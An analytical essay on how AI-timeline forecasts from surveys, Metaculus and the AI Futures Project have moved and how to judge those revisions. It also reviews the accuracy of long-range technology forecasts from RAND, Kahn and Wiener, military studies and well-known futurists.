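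Anthropic's employees have a financial interest in believing this, but they also see the technology before others. Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. So removing enthusiasts from a sample, or giving them less weight, could easily make the date less accurate. It is safer to show each group's date separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for its experts and superforecasters.

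### When they answered

A survey may be published years after its answers were collected. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* appeared on a preprint server in August 2025, but they collected the answers in 2012 and 2013, when few people outside the field had heard of deep learning. Their definition of human-level AI was also easier to meet than those in later surveys, since it required a machine to do *most* human professions as well as a typical person. Anyone who cites the paper as a 2025 forecast of human-level AI in the 2040s is presenting opinions more than a decade old.

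The gap between answers and publication is shorter for other surveys but still matters. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports answers from late 2019. The journal version of Grace and colleagues' survey came out in October 2025, exactly two years after the researchers answered. Respondents count years from the day they answer, so "a 50% chance within 24 years" in that survey means by 2047, not 2049.

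Later papers can add further mistakes when they summarize a survey. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives 2050 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues report 2060. The paper then describes the change to 2047 as a shift of 13 years. A reader who notices that 2050 and 2047 are three years apart can find the error by checking the original.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and announced that the results were "coming soon", but it doesn't appear to have published them. The newest HLMI estimate available from the series is therefore still 2047, which researchers gave in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 was released.

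## Checking how a median has moved

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but anyone can check how it has changed. Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question, which Anthony posted in January 2020, has one of the longest revision histories for AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the early medians, and saved copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) give most of the later ones.

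| Date of forecast | Median | Quartile range | Years ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not given | 30 | The Decoder |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | not given | 20 | The Decoder |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | not given | under 3 | The Decoder |
| 22 February 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 | 1 to 2 | Metaculus |
| 30 June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | 20 November 2025 to 4 December 2029 | 1.6 | Metaculus |
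| 5 September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | 10 January 2026 to 19 May 2030 | 1.6 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | not given | 2 | Metaculus |
| Between mid-May and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | about 1 | Metaculus |

January 2026 passed with the question still open, partly because hardly anyone has a reason to run the Atari test. This is only weak evidence that the 2023 forecast was poor, since the forecast gave just a 50% chance that the milestone would be reached by then.

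The fall of almost 17 years took about one year. Over the same period, the "general AI" median fell even further, from mid-2057 to October 2031. It later rose, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts it at 2033 in February 2026, two years later than in February 2025. By the autumn it was back to 2030.

Some of these changes may have happened without anyone changing their mind. The weakly-general question had about 20 forecasters at the start, 747 in 2023 and 1,591 by February 2025, so the 2050 and January 2026 medians come from largely different people.

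### Researchers and the AI Futures Project

The AI researchers' median date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues report medians of 2061, 2060 and 2047. The first change is too small to interpret, because the team originally published the 2022 figure as 2059 and small changes to its code and data cleaning also moved it by a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, so the researchers mostly revised their views of the more distant future.

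Individual forecasters' histories avoid the problem of changing membership. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the past AGI medians of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved both medians earlier by about a year and a half.

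| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The dates in these columns aren't all comparable. Kokotajlo's first two are guesses based on the 30% and 40% chances he had given for 2040, and the one from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", not AGI. AI Futures Project changed the question again in August 2026. It says its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, whereas some earlier ones may have allowed for government intervention. A date can become earlier just because the forecaster no longer allows for such delays.

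The largest recent revision followed a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

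They responded by bringing forward their dates for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the authors thought it would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A large revision is reasonable after an observation they had thought so unlikely, provided it is correct. METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

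### Revisions should not be predictable

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it today. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next month, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a forecaster is waiting for the results of a laboratory test. Good results would raise their probability for a milestone to 70%, and bad results would lower it to 25%. If they think good results have a one-in-three chance, their forecast now should be the weighted average, 40%. If they think the chance is two in three, the average is 55%, and a forecast of 40% would not fully account for how likely they think good results are.

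FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares the revisions of well-known AI forecasters, suggests that the direction of the next revision can be guessed, and sensibly treats that as a reason to update immediately.

Checking someone else's forecasts for this fault is harder. Lifland's medians moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16. The run weakly suggests that he was slow to accept the evidence, and it is weaker support if we noticed it only after looking through several forecast histories. Lifland's own notes support the same reading. He had discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them, and in 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two AI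 tests. The run ended in 2025, when his next two revisions both moved the median later.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a test that doesn't require judging whether the forecaster read the news correctly. For a forecast probability p, uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Over any period, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

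The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to q, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster already knows p, and the average of q has to be p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Here is an invented series for the chance that a robot will rewire a house unaided before 2031:

| Date | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
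|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 30% | | 0.21 |
| July 2026 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| January 2027 | 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| July 2027 | 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| January 2028 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The forecaster's four revisions add up to a movement of 0.21, but uncertainty is 0.03 higher than at the start. If the robot never arrives, the last step from 40% to 0% adds 0.16, for a total movement of 0.37. For a question that starts at 30% and eventually settles, the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty, 0.21.

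The excess proves nothing here, because rational forecasters will sometimes receive news that points one way and then the other. Movement can't be negative, so a total of 0.37 or more could occur in up to 0.21 / 0.37, or 57%, of cases without contradicting the rule. For a question that starts at 50%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5, by Augenblick and Rabin's simplest limit. A more careful proof lowers the limit to 2.69, and their simulations suggest the true figure is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take about 33 swings of 20 percentage points each.

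The test is more useful when applied to many questions at once. Augenblick and Rabin suggest pooling forecasts until total movement reaches at least 3. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. Sports prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, showed no clear excess movement after the two economists removed very rapid fluctuations.

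Excess movement usually means that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, while too little movement suggests that they underreact. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in experiments and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Most news about AI milestones is weak evidence, such as another benchmark score, so we should expect forecasts of those milestones to move more than the evidence justifies.

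### Dates have no natural scale

We can't use years instead of probabilities in this test, because Augenblick and Rabin show that *any* sequence of expected values could come from a rational person. A forecast that repeatedly swings between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very suspicious if the answer had to be 0 or 1, but quite ordinary if it could be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. To judge whether an expected year has moved too much, we need to know how uncertain the forecasters were. Median dates have the same problem, so we can't conclude from the fall from 2042 to 2026 alone that Metaculus forecasters were irrational.

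It is better to follow the probability for one fixed date. In all four Metaculus forecasts that come with a quartile range, the upper quartile is in 2029 or the first half of 2030. The chance of weakly general AI by the end of 2029 was therefore roughly 75% each time, dipping to perhaps 72% in September 2025. Between February and October 2025, the median date moved later by at least nine months. Someone who watched only the median would have thought that forecasters were becoming much more pessimistic, although the probability they gave for the end of 2029 had hardly changed.

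### When a receding date is reasonable

People often mock a technology that is "always 20 years away". But a forecast can recede forever without anyone having made a mistake.

Suppose the hazard rate is constant, as in the extrapolations from Kalshi's prices. The chance that nothing happens for t years is e^(−hazard × t), which reaches 50% when

t = ln 2 / hazard.

With a hazard of 0.139 a year, the median is five years ahead. If nothing happens in those five years, the hazard is still 0.139 and the median is another five years ahead:

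| Start of | Chance before 2031 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | start of 2031 |
| 2027 | 43% | start of 2032 |
| 2028 | 34% | start of 2033 |
| 2029 | 24% | start of 2034 |
| 2030 | 13% | start of 2035 |
| 2031 | 0% | start of 2036 |

The middle column falls every year because the table shows only the case in which the milestone doesn't arrive. This is consistent with the rule against predictable revisions, which applies to the average over all outcomes. At the start of 2026, there is a 13% chance that the milestone arrives within the year and the probability rises to 100%, and an 87% chance that it doesn't and the probability falls to 43%. The weighted average is about 50%, which matches the probability at the start of the year.

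Such a run isn't rare. Even if a forecaster has the hazard rate exactly right, there is a one-in-four chance that the technology won't arrive within ten years and a one-in-eight chance that it won't arrive within 15. If it hasn't arrived after 15 years, the median date will have moved from 2031 to 2046.

In the 67 days from 30 June to 5 September 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved 68 days later, almost exactly as it would under a constant hazard. In the next 55 days it moved another 184 days, which a constant hazard can't explain.

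A forecast date can reasonably move back by more than the time that has passed if the forecaster is unsure of the hazard. Suppose someone thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard of 0.3 a year, or hard, with a hazard of 0.05 a year. Their median is five years away. If five years pass without success, the chance that the problem is easy falls from 50% to 22%, and the median is then 9.4 years away. Someone whose median was 2031 in 2026 would therefore have a median of 2040 in 2031.

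The forecaster may also have grown less certain. A reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast range. It replied that the range should narrow on average, but could widen if AI turned out to be further off.

Silence also has consequences when a forecast stays the same. On the June 2025 Metaculus curve, there was about a 39% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by the beginning of August 2026. If forecasters had learned only that it had not, their probability for the end of 2029 should have dropped from 75% to

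(75 − 39) / (100 − 39) ≈ 59%.

The probability was still about 75% in mid-2026. Forecasters had presumably seen enough progress to make up for the year that had passed, or thought that a qualifying system already existed but nobody had tested it.

### What would count as bias

The best evidence of bias in a revision history is a pattern that would have let an outsider predict the next revision. If forecasters are unbiased and have just raised the probability for a fixed date on each of 100 unrelated questions, their next revisions should average close to zero. An average of five points up would mean they are reacting too slowly, and five points down would mean they overreacted the first time. The questions have to include those where the milestone arrived, because removing them would make the remaining probabilities fall even for perfect forecasters.

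A receding date is much more suspicious if the forecaster was confident. Suppose someone gives an event a 50% chance of happening within five years, and repeats the forecast twice more as each period passes without it. If those probabilities were right, the chance of three misses in a row was one in eight. Had the forecasts been 95%, it would have been one in 8,000. So we need the whole curve, or at least a late quantile such as the 90% date, to judge how much a receding date counts against a forecaster. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives such dates for AI that could replace an AI company's human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and his 90% date was April 2030, while Lifland's were January 2030 and October 2070. If no such system exists in 2031, and development has continued as fast as is technically feasible, that will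 be much stronger evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast than against Lifland's.

A constant hazard makes sense for a discovery that could come at any time, but not for a project with a list of steps. If engineers say that a power plant is ten years away because five two-year stages remain, it should be about six years away once they have finished two of them. If they still say ten, they have found new stages or underestimated the old ones, and after this has happened several times, their forecasts should allow for it.

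### Do predictions cluster around 20 years?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of AI predictions and found that more than a third of those with dates placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. They found no support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time for their own old age. They also concluded that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, but AI Impacts later traced that conclusion to a spreadsheet error.

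If people always answered "about 20 years", whatever they knew, their forecasts would be worthless. The medians from surveys and platforms don't fit that description:

| Source and date of forecast | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2012–2013 | 2040 | 27 to 28 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
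| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| The Decoder, Metaculus "general AI", about 2022 | mid-2057 | 35 |
| The Decoder, Metaculus "general AI", 2023 | October 2031 | 8 |
| Metaculus, "general AI", 2026 | November 2030 | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026, if AGI comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |

Only two of the eight are between 15 and 25 years. But a median may not show a cluster among the individual answers, and people do favour round numbers. In the 2023 survey, the typical researcher who named years for HLMI answered 5, 20 and 50. A cluster at exactly 20 may just be the result of people rounding numbers like 19 or 23.

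The lifetime theory fits even less well. The researchers' median wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 24 between 2016 and 2023, and their life expectancy can't have fallen by 21 years in that time. The wording of the question also moved their dates by decades, although the randomly assigned groups should have been similar in age. Some individuals may still be thinking wishfully, but identifying them would require each person's age as well as their forecast.

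### Why forecasts move together

Different sources have often changed direction at the same time. FutureSearch compared 15 forecasters, including individual researchers, company leaders and the Metaculus community. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved their dates later and only one moved earlier. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Wiblin (2026) describes the same swing in 2025, from excitement about the first reasoning models to much longer timelines in the second half of the year.

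The simplest explanation for forecasts moving together is shared news. If a new model does surprisingly well, everyone who hears about it should revise in the same direction, so their agreement doesn't mean anything is wrong, but their revisions all rest on the same evidence. The METR report prompted new forecasts from the AI Futures Project and several prominent people within days, and if METR's estimate proves too high, they will all have moved too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of them should have moved months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. He also worries that some have now overreacted.

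Forecasters also influence each other. Lifland attributed his mid-2024 move to 2035 partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed. In August 2026 he set one input to his forecast partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher. Learning from a well-informed colleague can improve a forecast, but it makes two similar dates weaker evidence than if the forecasters had worked independently.

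Surveying the same people twice makes it easier to see how many of them changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Yet 74% of the panelists stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more. The question was about AI's impact rather than a date, so the results aren't a direct check on the 15 public forecasters, but they suggest that opinion shifted less uniformly than those forecasters' revisions imply.

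## Testing old forecasts: the record of long-range technology prediction since the 1960s

A forecaster can revise a date sensibly for years and still be wrong, so measuring accuracy requires forecasts old enough to compare with events. Most such forecasts with horizons of 20 or 30 years come from the 1960s to the 1990s, when RAND, NASA, the United Nations and others published long lists of what to expect by 1984, 2000 or 2020.

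Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons in such lists for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that makes long-range forecasts about its own grants. He found it hard to learn much of value from them, and his reasons are a good guide to what a fair test needs.

### What a fair test needs

To be tested, a forecast has to be precise enough to be proved wrong. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 meets this condition. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 doesn't, because nobody specified how accurate they had to be. Another 1964 forecast, of a central data store with "wide access", came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

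Testing a forecast also requires data on what happened. In 1967, forecasters expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who checked this decades later found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

The old forecasters' calibration is also hard to judge, because most of them wrote "likely" or "possibly", or gave no indication of their confidence. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they gave each prediction a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

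Finally, a forecaster's record needs to be compared with a baseline, because anyone can get a perfect record by making safe predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years. To judge a forecaster, we need to know how a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have done on the same questions, and hardly anyone collected such answers at the time.

### Milestones that drop out of the count

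Even a test that meets all these conditions is biased if it drops the milestones that are still open, and the bias can be large. Suppose that in 1970 a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave 100 unrelated milestones a median date of 1990, and that each has a constant hazard rate. If we grade the forecasts in 2000, on average 50 milestones will have arrived before 1990 and 15 in the 1990s, and 35 will still be open.

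If we score only the 65 that have arrived, 77% of them arrived before the median date, and the average arrival was in 1982, about seven and a half years before that date. Scoring this way makes the forecaster look far too pessimistic, although the medians were exactly right.

If we keep the open milestones, we can't calculate an average error, because we know only that each is at least ten years late. But we can still find the median of all 100 errors, which is zero, as it should be.

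### RAND's median dates from 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is the oldest of the big studies and one of the few that published median dates. It used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to collect experts' opinions without the distortions of a meeting. The experts answer separately and anonymously, then see a summary of the group's answers, with the reasons for unusual ones, and can revise their own. Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and just over half of those worked for RAND as staff or consultants. The study had six panels and four rounds, with about 15 replies per panel in each round.

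Members of the science panel estimated the probability that each of 49 possible breakthroughs would arrive in various periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to find the year at which each member's probability for a breakthrough reached 50%, then took the median of those years. The quartiles they published show how much those years varied between members, but leave out each member's own uncertainty.

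The study follows three breakthroughs through the rounds:

| Breakthrough | Round 2: median (quartiles) | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | no new estimate | no new estimate |

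The median forecast date for personality drugs moved 67 years in about four months. Gordon and Helmer had sharpened the question's wording and some panel members had changed, so they couldn't tell what had caused the shift. Ten years later, RAND published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), in which he judged the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

Theodore Gordon later reviewed the results himself in *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016), listing forecasts that were "on target" and some "big misses". The original study ordered 31 breakthroughs by median date, and the first 19 had medians no later than 2000. Gordon counts 13 of those 19 as on target, including organ transplants, X-ray lasers and central data banks. He counts three as misses (fusion power, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, and limited weather control) and doesn't mention the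 other three.

The count of 13 out of 19 is limited evidence of accuracy, because Gordon calls his review cursory and asks only whether each breakthrough happened. To test the medians, we would need to know how many breakthroughs happened before their median dates, which should be about half. At least one of the 19 was hardly a forecast, since the American authorities had approved the contraceptive pill in 1960.

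The population panel erred in the other direction. It expected about 8 billion people by 2100, but the world had 7.8 billion by 2020, so the forecast was about 80 years too late, as Bauman notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own retrospective. The panel had forecast a population well below a simple extrapolation of past growth, and evidently adjusted too far.

### One prediction, three verdicts

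Automated language translation is on Gordon's list of successes. The panel's median date for it was 1972, and the size of the error depends on what we accept as a translator:

| What counts | Arrival | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A program in regular use, however clumsy | about 1970, when the US Air Force was using one for Russian documents | 2 years early |
| A free service for anyone with a web browser | 1997 | 25 years late |
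| Fluent translation of ordinary text | about 2015 | 43 years late |

A lenient grader can point out that the science panel's question didn't mention quality, and that RAND's automation panel had a separate item for translation with correct grammar. A strict grader can answer that nobody in 1964 would have called garbled text that a person had to repair a breakthrough. Both readings are defensible, but they give dates 45 years apart, a gap longer than the horizon of nearly every forecast in the studies below. A grader who makes many such choices in the same direction can make almost any forecaster look accurate or inaccurate.

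### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each prediction for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* They used a five-point scale, where 1 was a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong and 5 absurd. A prediction passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

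This rule can be oddly strict or lenient. An innovation fails if seven judges rate it 2 and one rates it 3, because the average is 2.125. It passes if four judges rate it 1 and four rate it 3, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened.

About 45% of the forecasts on the list passed. Albright divided the innovations into nine fields. About 80% passed in computers and communication, but less than 50% passed in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

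The result for computing is impressive, but some of those forecasts may have been easy. Companies were already buying computers in 1967, and without a baseline we can't tell how much foresight it took to predict they would buy many more.

Kahn and Wiener also came unusually close to stating their confidence. They wrote that, for each innovation, some responsible people would argue that it was very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive by 2000, or they may have meant only that 90 to 95 of them each had a good chance of arriving by then, perhaps 65% to 90%.

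He prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than that, each item had a chance above 83%. A forecaster who gave all 100 items a 90% chance and saw 45 come true would have a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than if they had said 50% every time.

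Kahn and Wiener insisted that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Even on the more lenient reading, they were overconfident, and their errors all went in the same direction, because a forecast that an innovation would arrive "by 2000" could only be wrong if it arrived late or never.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Among the large studies, Kott and Perconti (2018) report the result most favourable to forecasters. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* covers 81 forecasts for about 2020, taken from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts, and each forecast received at least four grades. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

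Graders could give partial credit, so the 76% figure doesn't mean that 76% of the forecasts came true. Six of the seven who assessed the forecast "a combat air platform will use tilt-rotor" gave it half a point. A technology earned full credit if any developed country had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale or tried one in the field. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew most about the subject.

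These choices were reasonable. Armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon, so counting only widely used systems would have tested the forecasters' knowledge of politics. The grading took place about two years before the deadline, so a few more technologies may have arrived in time.

But the study tells us little about how confident the forecasters were or how difficult their forecasts were. Kott and Perconti turned statements like "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" into plain predictions that the technology would be available by 2020, and they removed statements too vague to assess. They had no baseline, so we can't tell how many of the 81 forecasts would have seemed obvious to any well-informed officer in 1995. A forecast scored the same whether the system was ready in 1998 or in 2018.

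A much smaller study they cite has a clearer baseline. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, though they were predicting only whether each development would happen, not when.

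### Scoring the year itself

Two related studies scored forecasts on the year they predicted. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports a study for the US Defense Department that checked about 300 technology forecasts. Open Philanthropy then paid Mullins, one of the analysts on that study, to lead a similar one of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and was able to check 435, of which 128 were about technology. The others covered population, the economy, energy and the environment.

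In both studies, a forecast is a hit if the event happens within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a horizon of ten years, so the event must happen between 1997 and 2003. For a 30-year forecast, the margin is nine years each way. If the forecasters gave a range, Mullins used it instead of the 30% margin.

| Horizon | Hit rate, Fye and colleagues | Hit rate, Mullins |
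|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 years | 38–39% | not covered |
| 6 to 10 years | 38–39% | 34% (10 years only) |
| 11 to 20 years | 14% | 33% |
| More than 20 years | removed as outliers | 36% |

The steep fall after ten years in the first study doesn't appear in the second. One reason may be that Mullins included many population forecasts, which had a hit rate of 41%. But her technology forecasts also did well, at 37%. Two NASA documents supplied 65 forecasts and 34 of the hits, and NASA partly controls when its projects happen. If all 65 were about technology, the remaining technology forecasts had only 13 hits out of 63, or 21%.

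Mullins calculates that random guessing would also score 21%. She tested whether any forecasting method was clearly worse than guessing and found none that was, but this doesn't support her conclusion that every method beats guessing. Expert opinion had a hit rate of 17% in that test, lower than guessing. Muehlhauser finds the guessing baseline unconvincing and warns against drawing major conclusions from the study.

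The hit rule also suits median dates badly. Suppose a forecaster gets the median exactly right for events with a constant hazard. The chance that such an event arrives between 0.7 and 1.3 times the median wait is

2^(−0.7) − 2^(−1.3) ≈ 0.21.

So a perfect forecaster would have a hit rate of 21% on these events, the same as the random guesses. A low hit rate may mean that the forecaster was poor, or that the events were hard to time and the forecaster knew it. Readers can tell which only if the forecaster stated a range or a probability.

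The RAND study has one of the worst results in Mullins's collection, with 11 hits out of 61, but this score is a poor test of RAND's median dates. Mullins's rules exclude any forecast with a stated probability between 40% and 60%, which, taken literally, would exclude every median date. Her team apparently scored some of them as ranges instead. For example, the "reliable weather forecasts" item was recorded as a forecast for 1972 to 1988, the panel's quartile range. That range covered only the middle half of about 15 people's best guesses, and nobody at RAND had said that the event would probably fall inside it. Other items came from RAND's sketches of life in 1984 and 2000. The score does show that few of the events happened when a reader of the study would have expected them.

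### Experts, trends and the events still missing

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins's data support the finding about timing but not the one about whether events happen. Among events that had happened by 2018, quantitative trend forecasts were off by an average of 5.4 years and expert forecasts by 10. About 67% of the events forecast from quantitative trends had happened, compared with 33% of those forecast by experts.

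Neither result is strong evidence about experts in general. All but one of Mullins's expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so the comparison is largely between one unusually speculative 1964 document and three sober ones from NASA and the United Nations. RAND asked its panels to forecast breakthroughs, while the United Nations was extrapolating population trends.

Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, also found that forecasts were too early as often as they were too late. This would matter to anyone trying to correct a forecast date, but it probably results from leaving out the predicted events that haven't happened.

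After Mullins removed three extreme cases, 58 expert forecasts were left. Nineteen of the predicted events had happened, on average 6.3 years earlier than forecast, so on these alone the experts look too pessimistic. The other 39 had not happened. Almost all of those were due by 2000, so by 2018 they were at least 18 years late. Across all 58 forecasts, the median error is a delay of at least 18 years.

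The same problem affects the whole collection. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main analysis, 236 had come true at some point, and the finding about early and late errors is based on those alone. If half of the 236 came true late, and we also count the 187 that never came true as late, about 72% of the forecasts were late. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because some of the 187 were forecasts that a condition would continue, such as most of the world's people living in Asia, and those can't come true late. Still, the forecast events fairly clearly tended to arrive later than predicted or not at all.

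### Futurists and their graders

People disagree most about how to score forecasts when the forecasts come from one famous person. Arb Research, a consultancy, scored old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy took the results as a sign that futurists' record is better than its reputation. The programmer Dan Luu graded a different set of futurists and found that almost none of their checkable predictions had come true.

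Asimov's best-known forecasts show why people still hold both views. In 1964, when he also took part in RAND's study, he described the world of 2014. He expected a world population of 6.5 billion and a US population of 350 million, and the actual figures were about 7.1 billion and 317 million. Scientific American called this very close. He also expected underground homes to become popular and vehicles to float on compressed air. Admirers and critics can each quote the forecasts that suit them, so settling the matter requires scoring the full list.

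Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing convenient cases. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of the others, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Luu then added some people remembered as good predictors, including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%. Luu admits that this second group is not an independent sample. He also explains that Caplan mostly makes conservative predictions by betting against other people's bad ones. Caplan's 100% and Kurzweil's 7% are hard to compare without knowing how difficult each set of predictions was.

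Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86% accuracy. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that of 147 predictions, 115 were correct and 12 more were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Luu graded the list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. Counting near misses as correct can't explain the gap, because the claimed rate is still 78% without them. The dispute must be mostly about whether the 115 "correct" predictions really came true, or about which predictions to include.

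In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the deadline from 2011 to 2029. It had slipped 18 years in 15 years, more than the 15 that a constant hazard would justify. Luu traces the original error to Kurzweil's claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year each year, when the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

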